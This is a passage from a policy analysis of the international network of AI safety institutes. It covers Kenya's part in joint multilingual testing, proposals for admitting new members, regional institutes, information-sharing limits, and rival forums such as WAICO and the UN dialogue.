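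However, speakers living abroad are imperfect substitutes for people living in the country. For the multilingual exercise, the Canadian team translated prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked for help violating the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was not harmful there. For Hindi, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, an Indian service. The team considered this appropriate but acknowledged that such replacements were not always exact equivalents. A team in India might have started with the frauds that Indians encounter.

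A contractor in the right country would avoid these problems. Whether a Kenyan expert works for a Network member or for a company that a member has hired seems to make little difference to the quality of a single test. The stronger argument for membership is that a contractor tests what the client asks for, while a member can try to change what is tested, for instance by arguing that mobile money fraud deserves as much attention as bank fraud.

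Membership has given Kenya only a little of this control. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing content, such as tasks and translations, and setting the framework, which includes the types of harm, the scoring and the analysis. They found that Kenya's share of the content grew between the two exercises, while Singapore and the UK kept control of the framework. The members discussed the types of harm together, but Singapore built the tools for measuring them. They call this a "control gap" and argue that extra resources on the same terms would not close it.

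Adan and colleagues' own records complicate their argument, because the division of labour does not simply follow national income. Canada, which is rich, did not run models in either exercise as far as the reports show, and its tasks were similar to Kenya's. Australia ran tests in both, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the second. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role, and that leading institutes may have described their own work more fully. Canada could presumably have run the models if it had wanted to, but it is much less certain that Kenya could have. Whether Kenya has that ability matters more for its independence than who ran the models in 2025.

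Some other ways of taking part give developing countries even less control than membership does. African hospitals collected scans from 120 patients for the ultrasound study, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for that work. Researchers in Spain did all the design, training and analysis. The results were useful, but the hospitals were no better able to run the next study themselves. A member that buys fraud tasks from a Kenyan contractor could easily repeat this pattern.

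### What members get in return

Much of what the Network produces is free to everyone. Singapore's Moonshot software is open source, and the data from the multilingual exercise are public. Both tested models can be downloaded, so a Kenyan or Indian university could repeat the exercise in its own language without a member's permission. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests, but Kenya hardly needs one for this exercise. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026) and the new Engineering Playbook that the UK institute presented in Seoul are also available to outsiders.

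Membership also gives a country's team practice. The Kenyan team used Singapore's instructions for judging answers, compared difficult cases with eight other institutes and then wrote its own tasks for the next exercise. The discussions also changed the method. Members added a "not applicable" label for edge cases, and in the second exercise they kept the judge models' verdicts off the main labelling sheet so that the verdicts would not sway the human labellers. A team that only reads the final instructions misses the arguments behind them. On the public evidence, though, Kenya did not get practice in running the models, which is the skill it would most need to work alone.

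Members can also learn of a problem earlier. The multilingual exercise ended by February 2025, but its full report is dated June. For about four months, the teams that had labelled the answers knew in detail which safeguards failed in their languages. A government could use this time to warn a bank or phone company. There is no public evidence that Kenya did so, and the advantage was modest because the tested models were already in use. Early knowledge would be much more useful if members shared findings about unreleased models, but their agreements with companies may prevent this.

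The balance therefore depends on how a country uses its membership. If it sends people to translate and label answers, it gives the Network something valuable and gets some training in return. If it also has people at home who can reuse the tools, the exercise can start a national programme.

### What a team of five could do

INESIA wrote the Network's advice on what to prioritise when time, money, computing power or expertise is short. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests, test in more depth only if they find a signal, and report the limits of their work.

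Suppose Kenya gave this job to a team of five. One person could lead the team and deal with the officials who need the results, two engineers could run the models, and two Kiswahili speakers could write tasks and judge the answers. At least one of the speakers should know about fraud.

They would need a narrow question. Kenya plans to let companies try out products under official supervision, so a company might ask to test a Kiswahili customer service agent for mobile money. The question would be whether to let the agent deal with real customers. The team and the regulator would agree in advance on what would stop the trial, such as the agent carrying out in Kiswahili any fraud task it refuses in English.

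For a light test, the team could take the ten Kenyan fraud tasks, write another 20 and run all 30 in English and Kiswahili, for a total of 60 runs. If both speakers read every run and spend 15 minutes on each, they would need 30 hours in total, or about two working days each. The computing cost would be small. The company would have to provide access to the agent as a condition of the trial.

A test of 30 tasks can reveal a serious problem but cannot prove that the agent is safe. If the agent failed on ten of them, the regulator would have a good reason to stop. If it failed on none, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 10%. To lower that limit to about 1%, the team would need around 300 tasks without a failure.

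If the first results were worrying or unclear, the team could expand to 156 tasks per language, the size of the Network's exercise. At the same reading speed, this would take two people about two weeks each. They should label the answers separately, without seeing an automated verdict, and then discuss their disagreements. The engineers could also use those labels to check whether an automated judge was good enough in Kiswahili to take over some of the work when the company updated its agent.

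The team should not save time by skipping checks. Network members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators need quality control even when resources are limited, and AISI gives reading the transcripts as an example. In the cybersecurity part of the 2025 agent exercise, faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. A team that did not read the transcripts could mistake these faults for a lack of ability in the models. The team could more safely limit how much text an agent can process. When the members doubled this limit in the same tests, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), the agents had almost no additional successes.

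A team of five could not do everything the UK institute does. They could not responsibly test for biological weapons knowledge without specialists and secure facilities, and they would have no power to demand a company's unreleased model. They would struggle to keep up with every new release. For risks it could not test itself, Kenya would have to rely on other institutes' findings and ask whether they had tested in Kiswahili.

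## Proposed rules for admitting new members

In autumn 2024, two think tanks published the most detailed proposals so far for admitting countries to the Network, as advice for the San Francisco meeting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested several grades of membership, and CSIS suggested requiring a minimum level of expertise. Other researchers have since proposed regional institutes that could represent many countries at once. The members have not publicly adopted any of these ideas or published criteria of their own.

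### Three tiers of membership

In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's paper, Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership so that the Network could take in more countries without slowing its technical work. Full members, associates and observers would have different rights and duties.

| Tier | Who could join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | A country with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Votes, leads working groups and uses everything the members share | Takes part in all activities and helps to run the Network, for example by hosting meetings |
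| Associate member | A country whose government has only begun to work on AI safety | Joins working groups, uses some shared resources and follows decisions without voting | Contributes to working groups and shares relevant information |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Joins particular projects and uses selected resources | Gives expert advice |

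Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, because they would have access to all the information the network shares. Associate status could also be used for countries that do serious safety work but that core members hesitate to work with closely, either because their security is weak or because they are rivals, such as China. A country could therefore build a good institute and still remain an associate, and it might not know whether the reason was competence or trust.

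Associates would do most of their work in working groups. Adan and colleagues argued that even ten members have different priorities and skills, so a network that tries to do everything together may settle for whatever no member objects to. They proposed standing groups for long-term tasks, such as monitoring AI incidents, and temporary groups for single projects, such as building one evaluation. They thought temporary groups would suit newcomers best, because if a collaboration went badly, it would end with the project, and members would know more about whether to invite that country again.

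The joint testing exercises of 2025 already looked a lot like temporary working groups, with a few institutes leading and others choosing how much to do. The members could open the next exercise to one or two outside governments without first agreeing on a charter.

Of the plan's proposals, joint funding would help a poor country most. Working groups may be free to join, but taking part still requires money for staff time, travel and computing. Adan and colleagues proposed a common fund that could pay for a secretariat and cover the costs of members that could not otherwise take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based, for example, on the size of each economy. Companies and charities might sponsor particular projects if the Network had stricter transparency rules. No such fund is publicly known to exist.

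The proposed secretariat would be small. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would have permanent places, and one to three other core members would rotate through the rest. Associates and observers could give their views but would not hold a post.

### A minimum level of expertise

CSIS recommended a middle course between keeping the Network closed and admitting any country that wanted to join. It favoured a wider membership, partly because developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. But it worried that a bigger group would be slower and find it harder to agree, and that some newcomers would take up more of the other members' time than their contributions were worth. It therefore suggested that applicants first show they could contribute, for instance by having a minimum level of expertise and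 capacity. Countries that could not might work with the Network through partnerships with organisations such as the OECD, the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI.

The CSIS plan is harsher than the tiers proposed by Adan and colleagues, which would give a country with little expertise a lower grade of membership. Under the CSIS plan, that country would stay outside the Network and deal with it through another body, such as the OECD or the G20. The OECD is mostly a group of rich countries, and South Africa is the only African state with its own seat in the G20 (the African Union also has one), so that route would be indirect for much of Africa.

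CSIS also did not say how much expertise would be enough. As a test, an applicant could repeat part of the Network's first multilingual exercise and compare its scores with the published ones. A team that got similar results, or could explain why its results differed, would have shown the competence that matters for joint testing. This test would cost far less than setting up a full institute.

CSIS recommended that members have a say in the Network in proportion to the time, money, expertise and other resources they contribute. It expected this to reward the US and UK institutes with the leadership, and it openly wanted the US to lead. The rule gives members a reason to contribute, but it fits badly with a funding formula based on national income, under which Kenya would pay little and therefore have little say.

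Counting expertise as a contribution would help Kenya, which could cite its ten fraud tasks. Someone would still have to decide how ten tasks compare with a year of computing time, and the largest contributors would have the most influence over that decision.

### Standards without a seat in the Network

A country may care less about membership than about the testing rules its companies will one day have to follow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups that could write such rules with help from the institutes, based on how fast each could respond to changes in AI, how legitimate other countries would find it, and how much technical expertise it had.

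| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | What they would suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the eleven Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of two global standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Common terms and technical compatibility |

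These ratings are one researcher's judgement. The Seoul signatories are few and mostly agree with one another, so they could work quickly, but Fort acknowledged that others might see the result as a project of rich countries. The ISO and IEC committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, including Brazil, India, and countries with no AI safety institute, such as Rwanda and the Philippines.

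Each country has one representative on that committee, normally its national standards body. An AI safety institute would only advise the representative or nominate an expert for a technical group. So a government without an institute can already take part in this work without the Network's permission.

The drawback is that the two organisations are slow. They typically revise a standard every five years, which is a very long time in AI. They also charge for most of their standards, and the delegates tend to know more about standards than about AI. Institutes could advise their own countries' delegates on AI, but delegates from countries without institutes would still be short of advice.

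Fort thought governments could use both groups. The institutes could draft a standard among themselves, then submit it to the global committee. Developing countries could comment on the text or reject it there, but rich countries would have written the first draft, where most of the choices are usually made.

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN framework with common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Singapore is one of the Network's most active members, so its government evidently doesn't expect the Network to set rules and standards for the whole world. If the UN did so, the Network would have less reason to admit every country.

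### One institute for many countries

It would be wasteful for every country to build an institute just to qualify for membership. Adan and colleagues mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. The Network already has a working example in the EU's AI Office, which represents Germany, Italy and the 24 other EU states without their own seat. Other regions would have to start with much less than the AI Office, which has staff, money and a law to enforce.

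Africa has the most developed proposal. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for an African AI Safety Institute that would test models built on the continent, study the risks there and help governments deal with them. The institute would also represent African interests abroad and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. A shared institute makes sense because few governments there have started on their own. In a global index that Segun and colleagues cite, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

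Segun and colleagues describe in some detail what the institute would do, but they do not address the harder questions of who would host it, who would pay for it and how it would answer to the African Union's 55 member states. If the institute tests in only a few languages, a government whose languages are left out might not accept the institute as its representative.

In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) proposed that the Africa AI Council, a body set up by an alliance of 40 African countries, first gather existing experts in a temporary working group. This group could represent the Council in forums such as the Network, and a permanent task force would follow. They argued that pooling experts would be faster and cheaper than waiting for each government to build its own capacity, and that the task force could become a forum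 for sharing knowledge once national units had matured.

They also wrote of Africa's "exclusion" from the Network's discussions, which overlooks Kenya's membership, though nobody appointed Kenya to speak for other African countries. The two proposals also have authors in common. Wiaterek and Abungu both worked on the paper by Segun and colleagues, as did Adan, the lead author of the plan for tiers. These ideas therefore have less independent support than the number of papers suggests.

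Neither African body seems to have got past the proposal stage. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reported in September 2025 that the continent still had no dedicated centre for AI safety policy or research. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative leads the closest equivalent, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, a senior British official hoped it would become a "centre of gravity for African-led research". The Hub works with governments but does not act on behalf of any, so it could join the Network's projects as an observer but could not hold a seat for the continent.

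The leaders of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's main intergovernmental organisation, adopted a declaration on an AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, in October 2025. Their digital ministers endorsed it in January 2026, and The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that its secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. The US-ASEAN Business Council described plans for a governing council of senior officials and a headquarters that would open early in 2026.

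ASEAN AI SAFE has taken longer than that to set up. In July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *Remarks At the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that it "will be formally established within this year". The declaration had left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would fund it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

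Its main purpose is also cooperation, training and policy advice. It may never run tests itself, which would make it an odd fit as a core member. In the meantime, Singapore, which belongs to both groups, could pass information between them.

No similar body is publicly known in Latin America, where Brazil's announced institute is a national one.

If a regional institute applied, the members would have to decide whether a country in the region that already had a seat could keep it. France sits in the Network alongside the EU, so Kenya could presumably keep its seat if an African institute joined. Italy might then object to being represented only by the EU.

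### Why sensitive results limit the membership

The strongest practical reason to keep the Network small is that institutes handle information that could do harm if it leaked, and each new recipient adds another chance of a leak. As an invented example, if each of ten members independently had a 2% chance of leaking a given document in a year, the chance of at least one member leaking it would be about 18%. With twenty such members, it would be about 33%. If the ten newcomers had weaker security and a 5% chance each, it would be about 51%. Expansion is therefore much riskier if nobody checks the newcomers' security.

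Adan and colleagues warned that a company might refuse to let an institute test its model if it knew the results would be shared more widely. They advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, even with only ten members. One reason was that the EU's AI Office is a regulator, so a company might not want it to see everything the UK's institute sees.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the UK and US institutes consider whether information is commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, they should share the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, they should hold it back, though they might still give it to a close ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case.

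This gives three groups:

- Share by default: lessons about how to run an institute, standards for evaluations and for managing risks, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- Decide case by case: early research results, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed testing methods, and test results for models that are already on the market.
- Hold back by default: access to unreleased models, test results from before a release, company secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

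Detailed testing methods are a good example of the difficulty, even though they may look harmless. To find out whether a model can help with something dangerous, testers often have to write instructions that get it to try, and those instructions would be just as useful to somebody who wanted the dangerous help.

Thurnherr was writing about the Network as it stood, but the three groups show that expansion could hurt the sharing of material in the middle group. A newcomer with poor security could make the other members reluctant to share detailed methods or full test results that they might otherwise have shared. The UK and the US would withhold the most sensitive material even from a Network of ten, so an eleventh member would not change that. The least sensitive material is safe to give to almost anyone, and the members already publish a lot of it.

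A rapid expansion could also prevent the ten institutes from developing the greater trust that may come from years of working together.

The same sorting weakens one argument for joining. Wiaterek and colleagues wrote that African countries need a place in forums like the Network to get crucial risk information that others will not volunteer. Some of that information is in the middle group, so a member might get it. But even members should not expect early warning about an unreleased model.

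Institutes could also share information based on the project rather than on membership. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Four of the ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so such a group may well exist already. They also cited the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, as a model for secure channels between governments. With such channels, a new member could work on fraud tests in its own language without having access to documents about biological weapons.

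Sharing too little also has drawbacks. Thurnherr noted that in a young science several institutes should check important results for themselves, which they can't do without the methods. Thurnherr also expected the sorting to change over time, for instance if the institutes gained legal powers to demand information from companies. Australia's planned law on independent evaluation could be an early case, since a company could not respond to a leak by withdrawing its cooperation.

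### Two applicants

Malaysia, for example, might apply soon. In November 2026 its digital minister told parliament that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research, test and assess AI risks and develop evaluation methods, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Suppose the institute opens with eight staff and applies to the Network the next month.

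Whether Malaysia's eight-person institute would qualify it for core membership depends on which part of the proposal the members follow. In their summary of the tiers, Adan and colleagues ask for an "established" institute, which Malaysia would have. In their fuller description, they give a "well-resourced" institute as the example, and one with eight people would hardly count. The members would probably make Malaysia an associate. Its staff could join a working group on, say, tests in Malay, but would have no vote on the Network's next steps.

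Under the CSIS approach, the staff would first have to show that they can do the work. Eight competent people could do so within a few months by repeating a published exercise, and Malaysia might then become a full member sooner than under the tiered approach. Under either approach, Malaysia would have to satisfy the other members about security, and a new institute has no record to show them.

The second applicant is a hypothetical African government in Kenya's position in 2025, with a technology envoy and a national AI strategy but no institute. The country could be an associate if the members accepted the strategy as "some focus on AI safety". It would more likely be an observer if the strategy were mostly about economic growth.

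The country's membership status would matter less than who represented it. An envoy can speak at a meeting of directors but is not much use in a working group investigating why two institutes got different scores. The government would get more out of associate status if it named a university team to do the technical work and the joint fund paid for it. CSIS would probably send this country to a partner organisation. A regional institute would suit it better than either option, because the envoy could press for the country's priorities while a shared staff ran the tests. However, Africa has no such institute.

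### Kenya and Australia under the same rules

A strict version of the core tier would have excluded some founders. Kenya and Australia had no institutes in 2024, so they would have started as associates at best. On the strictest reading, Canada, France and South Korea would also have been excluded, leaving only five of the ten members.

The rule would also have excluded Australia and Kenya, which both did useful work in the joint exercises of 2025. It is easy to check whether a country has an institute, but having one is only a rough guide to whether the country will do useful work.

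A looser reading of "equivalent national bodies" would have admitted all ten, but it would have meant counting an envoy's office as equivalent to the UK's institute. A rule that loose would admit almost any government that applied.

Adan and colleagues did not say what should happen to founders that did not meet their criteria. The members could let all ten founders keep full status, whether or not they have an institute. Kenya would then be a core member without an institute, while Malaysia had an institute but was still waiting as an associate. The alternative is to demote Kenya, which seems unlikely to agree. As far as outsiders can tell, the members decide by consensus, so Kenya may be able to block its demotion.

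### Whether an associate could move up

Tiered membership could make the present inequality permanent, with core members getting further ahead each year. Core members would hold the votes, lead the working groups and decide who else could join, and two of them would have permanent places in the secretariat. An associate would need experience with the detailed methods to become a core member, but might not see those methods until it became one.

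The reply is that the lower tiers can lead to full membership. Adan and colleagues expected more secretariat places to rotate as more countries built strong institutes, and CSIS thought that members' roles could shift as their institutes matured. For India or Malaysia, which have no standing in the Network, associate status would be an improvement even if it never led to full membership.

But neither proposal includes a rule for promotion, so an associate would depend on the goodwill of the core members to advance. The members could fix this fairly easily by promising core status to any associate that had run its share of the tests in two joint exercises and passed a security review. They could use the joint fund to help poorer associates meet both conditions. They could also make associate status expire after, say, three years, when the members would have to either promote the country or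 explain in writing what it still lacked.

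## Is the network a club of rich states?

Nearly all of the Network's members are rich, and rich members have led all of its work that has a named leader. So far, though, the members have had little power over countries outside the Network. Whether "a club of rich states" is a fair criticism depends on what "club" means and on whether the members' guidance becomes rules that other countries must follow.

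### Two meanings of "club"

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan analysed groups that share something, such as a swimming pool, and can exclude others from using it. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop growing once the crowding outweighs the savings. This kind of club does outsiders no harm beyond denying them the use of the pool.

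*The Club Model of Multilateral Cooperation and Problems of Democratic Legitimacy* (2001), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, uses "club" to describe how ministers from a small number of mostly rich countries made the rules for trade and finance after the Second World War, largely out of public view. Developing countries that joined later were often suspicious of rules they had not helped to write.

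The Network is only partly a club in Buchanan's sense. Anyone can read its guidance or download Singapore's testing software, and one government's use of them doesn't limit another's. Only members get practice in joint tests, access to some detailed methods and early results, and a say in what to test next.

Critics usually mean a club in Keohane and Nye's sense. China, for example, has argued that a few advanced economies should not shape AI governance alone, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). Applied to the Network, the criticism rests on three premises: the members are rich, their decisions affect outsiders, and the work does not justify excluding other states.

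### The members' share of the world's people

Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income economy, but population is a clearer measure of how much of the world is outside the network. The table uses the United Nations' mid-2025 projections from *World Population Prospects 2024*, except for the EU, where it uses Eurostat's figure. It counts France once, as part of the EU.

| Member | Population (millions) |
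|---|---|
| European Union, including France | 450 |
| United States | 347 |
| Japan | 123 |
| United Kingdom | 70 |
| Kenya | 58 |
| South Korea | 52 |
| Canada | 40 |
| Australia | 27 |
| Singapore | 6 |
| **All members** | **1,173 (14% of the world)** |
| **All members plus India** | **2,637 (32% of the world)** |

The 14% figure is generous because it includes Germans, Italians and others whose governments have no seat of their own. Counting only France from the EU lowers the share to just under 10%.

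About three quarters of people in high-income countries live in member states, compared with less than 1% of people in all other countries. By this measure, the members are clearly rich.

Adding India would more than double the share. Most people in member countries would then live in developing ones, although only two of the eleven members would be developing countries. Each member has one seat whatever its size, so admitting India would change the population figure far more than it would change who makes the decisions.

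Population matters here because people in nearly every country use the same few models, and most of these people live in countries that take no part in the Network's tests. It is still a crude measure for a technical group, because a country's population does not show how well it can test models.

### Who leads the work

Membership alone does not show who is in charge. Seven pieces of the Network's work have named leaders or authors.

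| Work | Led or written by |
|---|---|
| Pilot test, 2024 | Singapore, UK, US |
| Multilingual exercise, 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK |
| Exercise on AI agents, 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK |
| Research agenda on AI-generated content | Australia, Canada |
| Paper on testing whole AI systems, 2026 | Singapore |
| Paper on what evaluators should share, 2026 | Canada |
| Paper on priorities when resources are limited, 2026 | France |

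Singapore has four of the 14 lead credits, the UK has three, Canada and Japan have two each, and Australia, France and the US have one each. All of these are high-income members. Kenya has none, but neither do the EU and South Korea, so Kenya's absence is not good evidence that the other members keep a poorer one from leading.

To lead, a country needs money for permanent staff, but it does not have to be large, as Singapore also shows. Singapore has about 0.5% of the members' population and no company on the scale of OpenAI or Google, but it has led or written more of this work than any other member.

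The count leaves out texts the members issued jointly, including the mission statement and the July 2026 guidance. Nobody has published who drafted which part. The UK coordinates the guidance, and the members wrote it to build on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, according to AISI. If the joint texts had named authors, counting them would probably have made the leadership look more concentrated.

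### What outsiders have to live with

The members cannot compel outside governments to do anything and have little power to compel each other. In this respect, the network differs greatly from the clubs that Keohane and Nye described.

The Network is a less powerful club than the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body. The Task Force has about 40 members, but it assesses countries all over the world and publishes a "grey list" of those with weak controls. It added Kenya, a non-member, in February 2024. Listed countries can find it harder and more expensive to deal with foreign banks. The Network has no such list, and there is no public case of an outside government or company having to follow its guidance.

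Members' own laws could change that. For example, Australia's planned law would require evaluators, who may well use the guidance. An Indian or Brazilian company offering a frontier model in Australia would then have to pass tests whose methods neither India nor Brazil helped develop.

The members already affect outsiders a little by leaving some languages untested. The first multilingual exercise covered ten languages but not Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese or Spanish, each with more than 200 million speakers. It could not have found a safeguard that fails in Portuguese, and most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. But a wider membership would not have guaranteed better coverage, since the exercise left out Portuguese and Spanish even though Portugal and Spain were represented through the EU. Outsiders can also run the missing tests themselves, as other researchers have done in Bengali.

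The claim that the members' decisions affect outsiders is therefore weak now, but it could become much stronger within a few years. By then the existing members would have chosen most of the methods, so a government has a reason to join before the guidance is binding on anyone.

### Whether the work needs so small a group

Defenders of a small Network can point to its speed. The members launched it in November 2024, had published two large joint exercises by July 2025 and completed a guidance document a year later. By comparison, UN member states committed to a dialogue on AI governance in September 2024, agreed on the terms in August 2025 and held the first two-day session in July 2026, according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The comparison is rough, because organising a political forum for 193 states is a different and harder job, but it gives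 some idea of how long a universal body takes to get started.

However, the speed may have come more from having few leaders than from having few members. Another country translating prompts and judging answers in its own language would have required some extra coordination, but it could have done most of its work in parallel with the others. In Buchanan's terms, the network does not look crowded yet. Crowding is more likely to hinder the members' attempts to agree on guidance, because each new government can object to the text.

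The guidance is also public and voluntary, so a country outside the network can use what it likes and ignore the rest. This is a good answer to the complaint that outsiders lose access to the work, but it does not help a government that wants to change the work.

A third defence is that few states can test frontier models anyway. Figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI give this some support. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries shared the remaining 10%.

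But these figures do not match the list of members. If members had been chosen for their computing power, the Network would have begun with the US and China and had little reason to include Kenya or Australia. Testing a model also takes far less computing power than building one.

The need to protect dangerous findings is a better reason for caution, and it justifies withholding some documents from some members. But it does not explain why the Network has no published conditions for joining, or why it has not opened its less sensitive projects to outsiders, for example through tiered membership.

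On balance, the network's work justifies a small leadership group and restricted access to sensitive results, but not a membership list that has no criteria and has not changed in two years. The lack of criteria and changes may be an oversight rather than a policy.

### The argument from legitimacy

Even if outsiders lose little today, leaving them out might make later agreements harder. Governments may eventually want worldwide rules on advanced AI, such as a limit on what companies can release. Countries that had no part in the early work would have less reason to trust the evidence behind those rules, and some might refuse to apply them.

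Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, provide much of the support for this view, though they were writing before the Network existed. They argue that countries of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, could affect whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They give three technical reasons:

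- Some of these countries could host the supercomputers or data centres that companies use to train advanced models.
- Developers there could adapt powerful models that other companies have released openly.
- Companies may depend on workers there to rate models' answers during training.

In each case, a government's decisions at home could make a global rule more or less effective. A strict limit on training in the US would achieve less if a company could move the work to a country that did not accept the limit.

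Finally, they argue that developing countries have often influenced international rules, including those on climate change and intellectual property. In the 1990s and 2000s, many of these countries argued that public health should come before drug patents, and World Trade Organization members accepted much of this in a 2001 declaration. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. A government that believed this might see a safety rule as an attempt by richer countries to hold it back.

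Their examples also show how loosely people use "Global South", since they include Singapore, which is among the richest countries in the world. By their definition, the Network has two members from the Global South, and one of them, Singapore, has led more of its work than any other member. This does not help Ethiopia or Bolivia much, because Singapore's interests in AI are closer to Britain's than to theirs.

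One good reply to the argument from legitimacy is that the Network does not make rules, so it may not need the kind of consent a treaty needs. People generally accept a thermometer because it works, even if their country had no part in designing it. But the members' tests involve judgements that a thermometer does not, such as what counts as a harmful answer, and reasonable people in Nairobi and Ottawa may disagree about those.

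The other reply is that a seat may bring little legitimacy. If a government sends nobody to meetings and has no staff to run the tests, listing it as a member could make the Network look more representative than it is. Developing countries might find that more irritating than a group that is openly made up of rich states.

The argument also includes a prediction that countries left out of one forum will put their effort into others. Several alternative forums took shape in July 2026, so there is now some evidence about which ones those countries have turned to.

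### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela; the remaining signatory is Nicaragua.

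Five more countries (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed at a ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) put the total at 38 by mid-August. WAICO gained nine members in about a month, while the Network has gained none in two years.

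SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of WAICO's members and cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's population. (SESEC represents European standards bodies in China.) UN projections put their share lower, at about 40%, which is still almost three times the Network's share. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that 40%.

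WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Any state can join, and the council can admit others as observers, so WAICO already has a written route to entry, which the Network lacks. SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO: training people and helping developing countries get access to AI, matching countries that need AI products with those that supply them, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

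Chinese President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread evenly over the other low-income and middle-income economies, that would be about eight places per country each year. This is small for a national programme, but it is twice the number of Kenyans who worked on the Network's 2025 exercises.

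In November the organisation was still more of a plan than a working body. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a Chinese-language report, covers a foreign ministry briefing on 9 November. The spokesman said that China had been the first country to ratify the agreement and would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. He said it had 38 founding members, the same number as in August.

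Safety is among WAICO's aims. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says the organisation should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But none of the three priorities is about testing models, and WAICO has announced no joint evaluations.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to the Network's work came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, the academy invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. If WAICO's members accepted, developing countries could have a second set of testing methods to choose from, and companies might have to satisfy both.

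WAICO could also turn out to be a club, and *China's new AI Club* (Bhadauria, 2026), by an Indian commentator, already calls it one. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI, although membership is not closed and most members are developing countries. In Keohane and Nye's sense, one powerful government setting the terms can be as much of a problem as ten governments doing so. SESEC thought it an open question whether the members would have a real say or would end up adopting Chinese standards. An academic interviewed by Outlook Business warned that poorer members could become dependent on another country's technology, and urged them to insist on open models and control of their own data.

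### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN's forums are the most inclusive. All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The participants discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety and human rights. They will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate beyond that session.

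The consultations before the meeting help to explain why many governments have not pressed to join the Network. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. IANS reported that India called in Geneva for closing capacity gaps first, which fits this pattern. Governments with these priorities might well prefer training places to a seat in a group that compares test results.

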